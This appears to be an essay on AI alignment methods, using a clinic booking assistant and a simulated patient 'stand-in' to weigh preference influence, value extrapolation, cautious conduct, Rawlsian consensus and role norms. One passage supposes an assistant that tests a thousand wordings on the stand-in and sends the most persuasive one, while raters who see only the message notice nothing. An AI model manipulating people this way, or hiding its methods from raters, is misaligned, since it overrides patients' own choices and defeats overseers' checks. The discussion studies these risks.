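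Kanwal and Tran propose that designers control this influence so that people's preferences stay coherent as they develop, rest on accurate beliefs, involve no manipulation, and have people's own approval on reflection. These conditions are attractive, but the influence can itself produce approval on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest another criterion, under which an AI manipulates a person if it pushes her into situations where she acts badly by the standard of her own reward function. Applying this criterion requires knowing that reward function, which her behaviour alone doesn't determine.

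Fixing the loss at its original values would avoid the problem, but it would also ignore the times people change their minds for good reasons. Schools and public health campaigns set out to change preferences, and most people accept much of what they do. The argument also does not apply to every use of an estimate. If the clinic tests a new assistant on patients who have never used it, the assistant has had no chance to influence their ratings.

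For later tests, the clinic could introduce the assistant at half of its sites and survey patients at all of them. If approval rises only where patients use the assistant, the clinic knows that using it caused the change. It can then interview those patients about why they changed their minds, but it still has to judge whether their reasons are good.

### Extending people's values to the new case

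*Value extrapolation* means extending people's values from the cases they have judged to cases that their concepts don't yet cover. Franklin and colleagues argue that AI alignment requires being able to do this safely for concepts in general. In one version, designers gather people's reactions to many cases and their preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be less swayed by fear. They then combine the two into a function that also applies to new cases.

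To apply this to the stand-in, the designers could look for familiar cases that also separate accuracy from permission. They might ask patients about a husband who answers for his wife without her permission and always guesses correctly, and about a daughter who sometimes guesses wrong but whose mother has appointed her to answer. If patients object to the husband and accept the daughter, permission matters to them more than accuracy. The clinic then has a reason, which no rating in the square could have provided, not to use a stand-in without the patient's permission.

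The comparison is limited because a stand-in, unlike a daughter, can answer ten thousand questions overnight and can be copied and sold. Patients who gave a daughter permission might therefore still reject a stand-in. Somebody has to decide whether these differences matter morally, and people who agree about the husband and the daughter may disagree about that.

AXRP's interview with Armstrong covers when extrapolation is possible and whether a concept has only one correct extension. If it has several, the assistant could limit itself to cases where they agree. For example, it might use the stand-in to move a routine check-up by ten minutes, with the patient's permission, and leave all other decisions to her.

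The method also needs normative assumptions. A designer who asks what patients would think if they were better informed and calmer has to decide what counts as calm and which information is relevant. Extrapolation makes those choices explicit and produces useful new questions, but the designer can't derive the choices from the answers.

### Cautious conduct without a full account of values

Some AI safety researchers think a system can behave acceptably without knowing how to extend people's values to every strange case. It needs a good idea of what people widely regard as unobjectionable, and it should do nothing, or ask, when none of its options clearly qualifies. If Alice tells a human assistant to be as helpful as he can, to avoid anything she would find disastrous, and to leave things alone when in doubt, he can probably manage. He would find it far harder to write down her preferences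 for every conceivable situation and then pursue them without restraint.

The stand-in looks like a good case for this view. An assistant that recognised it as unfamiliar would not use it and would ask the staff whether it should. Until they decided, patients would answer their own booking questions as before. An estimated loss could support this kind of caution, because the designers would only need it to identify clearly acceptable behaviours and could let the assistant refuse the rest.

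Such caution has drawbacks, however. Patients dislike an assistant that asks about every change, and the assistant has to know what matters to them to ask only about the important ones. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A system that runs an electricity grid may have to act within seconds, and a clinic that waits too long may lose a slot for an urgent treatment.

A more serious difficulty is that an assistant's conduct can look ordinary even when its methods are unusual. Suppose the assistant stops using the stand-in to give consent, but tests a thousand wordings on it overnight and sends the patient the one most likely to make her agree. Raters who saw only the short, polite message she receives would give it a low loss, because nothing in it is unusual, so they would also need to know how the assistant chose it.

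Defenders of the cautious approach reply that designers should give a system an aim that rules out manipulating people, rather than train it merely to look acceptable to raters. The system would then not search for the irresistible wording. If an assistant finds that a patient's answer depends on how it phrases the question, it could ask her how she wants such questions phrased. Critics answer that a system must understand human values well to tell manipulation from explanation and to know which questions are worth raising.

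Both sides therefore agree that the system needs some knowledge of values, but disagree about how much. The cautious view seems right for the clinic, since the staff are nearby and most bookings can wait. It is less convincing for a system that is much more capable than the people it consults and must act quickly in new situations. In either case, the designers would have to check the system's aims using something other than ratings of how its behaviour looks.

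### Principles that people could accept

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people in a free society would go on disagreeing about how to live. He looked for common principles that they could all endorse, each for their own reasons, and called such agreement an *overlapping consensus*. Applying this approach to AI means looking for principles for a system's conduct that people could accept through a fair procedure, without first identifying the true moral theory or averaging everyone's preferences.

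It is attractive partly because it gives designers grounds for disregarding some preferences. People sometimes want to see others humiliated, and people who have had little all their lives may ask for less than they are due. A survey would count both kinds of preference as stated.

One candidate principle for the stand-in is that nobody may make decisions in a patient's name unless she has consented and can withdraw her consent. A patient who cares most about privacy and one who cares most about speed can both accept this, since each can decide for herself. Rawls also proposed choosing principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, as if one did not know which person one would turn out to be. Someone who didn't know whether she would welcome or dread her stand-in would have a good reason to choose such a rule.

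The principle clearly covers the assistant that secretly consults a stand-in. It is less clear on whether ticking a box on a registration form counts as agreement, or whether the clinic may keep the stand-in after the patient dies. People who accept the principle would still have to decide what it means in such cases. They might also disagree about which procedure is fair, or whether relatives and receptionists should take part in it.

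Here the clinic could use ratings for a narrower purpose, to find out whether patients endorse the principle after hearing the objections. Strong support would be evidence that the principle is acceptable, but it wouldn't show that the procedure behind it was fair to the people who objected.

### Norms that belong to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant. They say everyone with a stake in a system's conduct should help negotiate its standards. Different systems would then follow different standards, and none would have to represent the preferences of all humanity.

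The clinic's assistant does much of a receptionist's work, so the receptionist's role gives some guidance about how to use the stand-in. A receptionist may remember that a patient prefers mornings and offer her a morning slot, but may not impersonate her when another clinic calls. Similarly, the assistant could consult the stand-in to pick a time to suggest, but could not treat its answer as the patient's consent or let other clinics question it. The clinic could adopt this rule as soon as the technology arrived, before anyone had rated it.

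The rule might soon become inadequate, because the norms of human roles assume human limits. No receptionist has remembered everything 5,000 patients wrote to her, so nobody needed a rule about what she could infer from it. Even the permitted use might trouble patients once they learned how much the assistant could guess. Existing norms can also be bad. Doctors once commonly kept cancer diagnoses from patients, and a system that followed their profession's standards would have done the same. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards rather than simply inherit them.

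Their approach would also change the questionnaire. They criticise current practice for confusing people's judgements about a particular norm with their all-things-considered preferences. The clinic's question about how bad a behaviour is mixes convenience, privacy and consent. The clinic could instead ask separately whether consulting the stand-in breaches confidentiality, whether it counts as asking, and whether patients would find it useful. It could put these questions to patients, receptionists and staff at other clinics, and give the answers to the people who write the assistant's standard.
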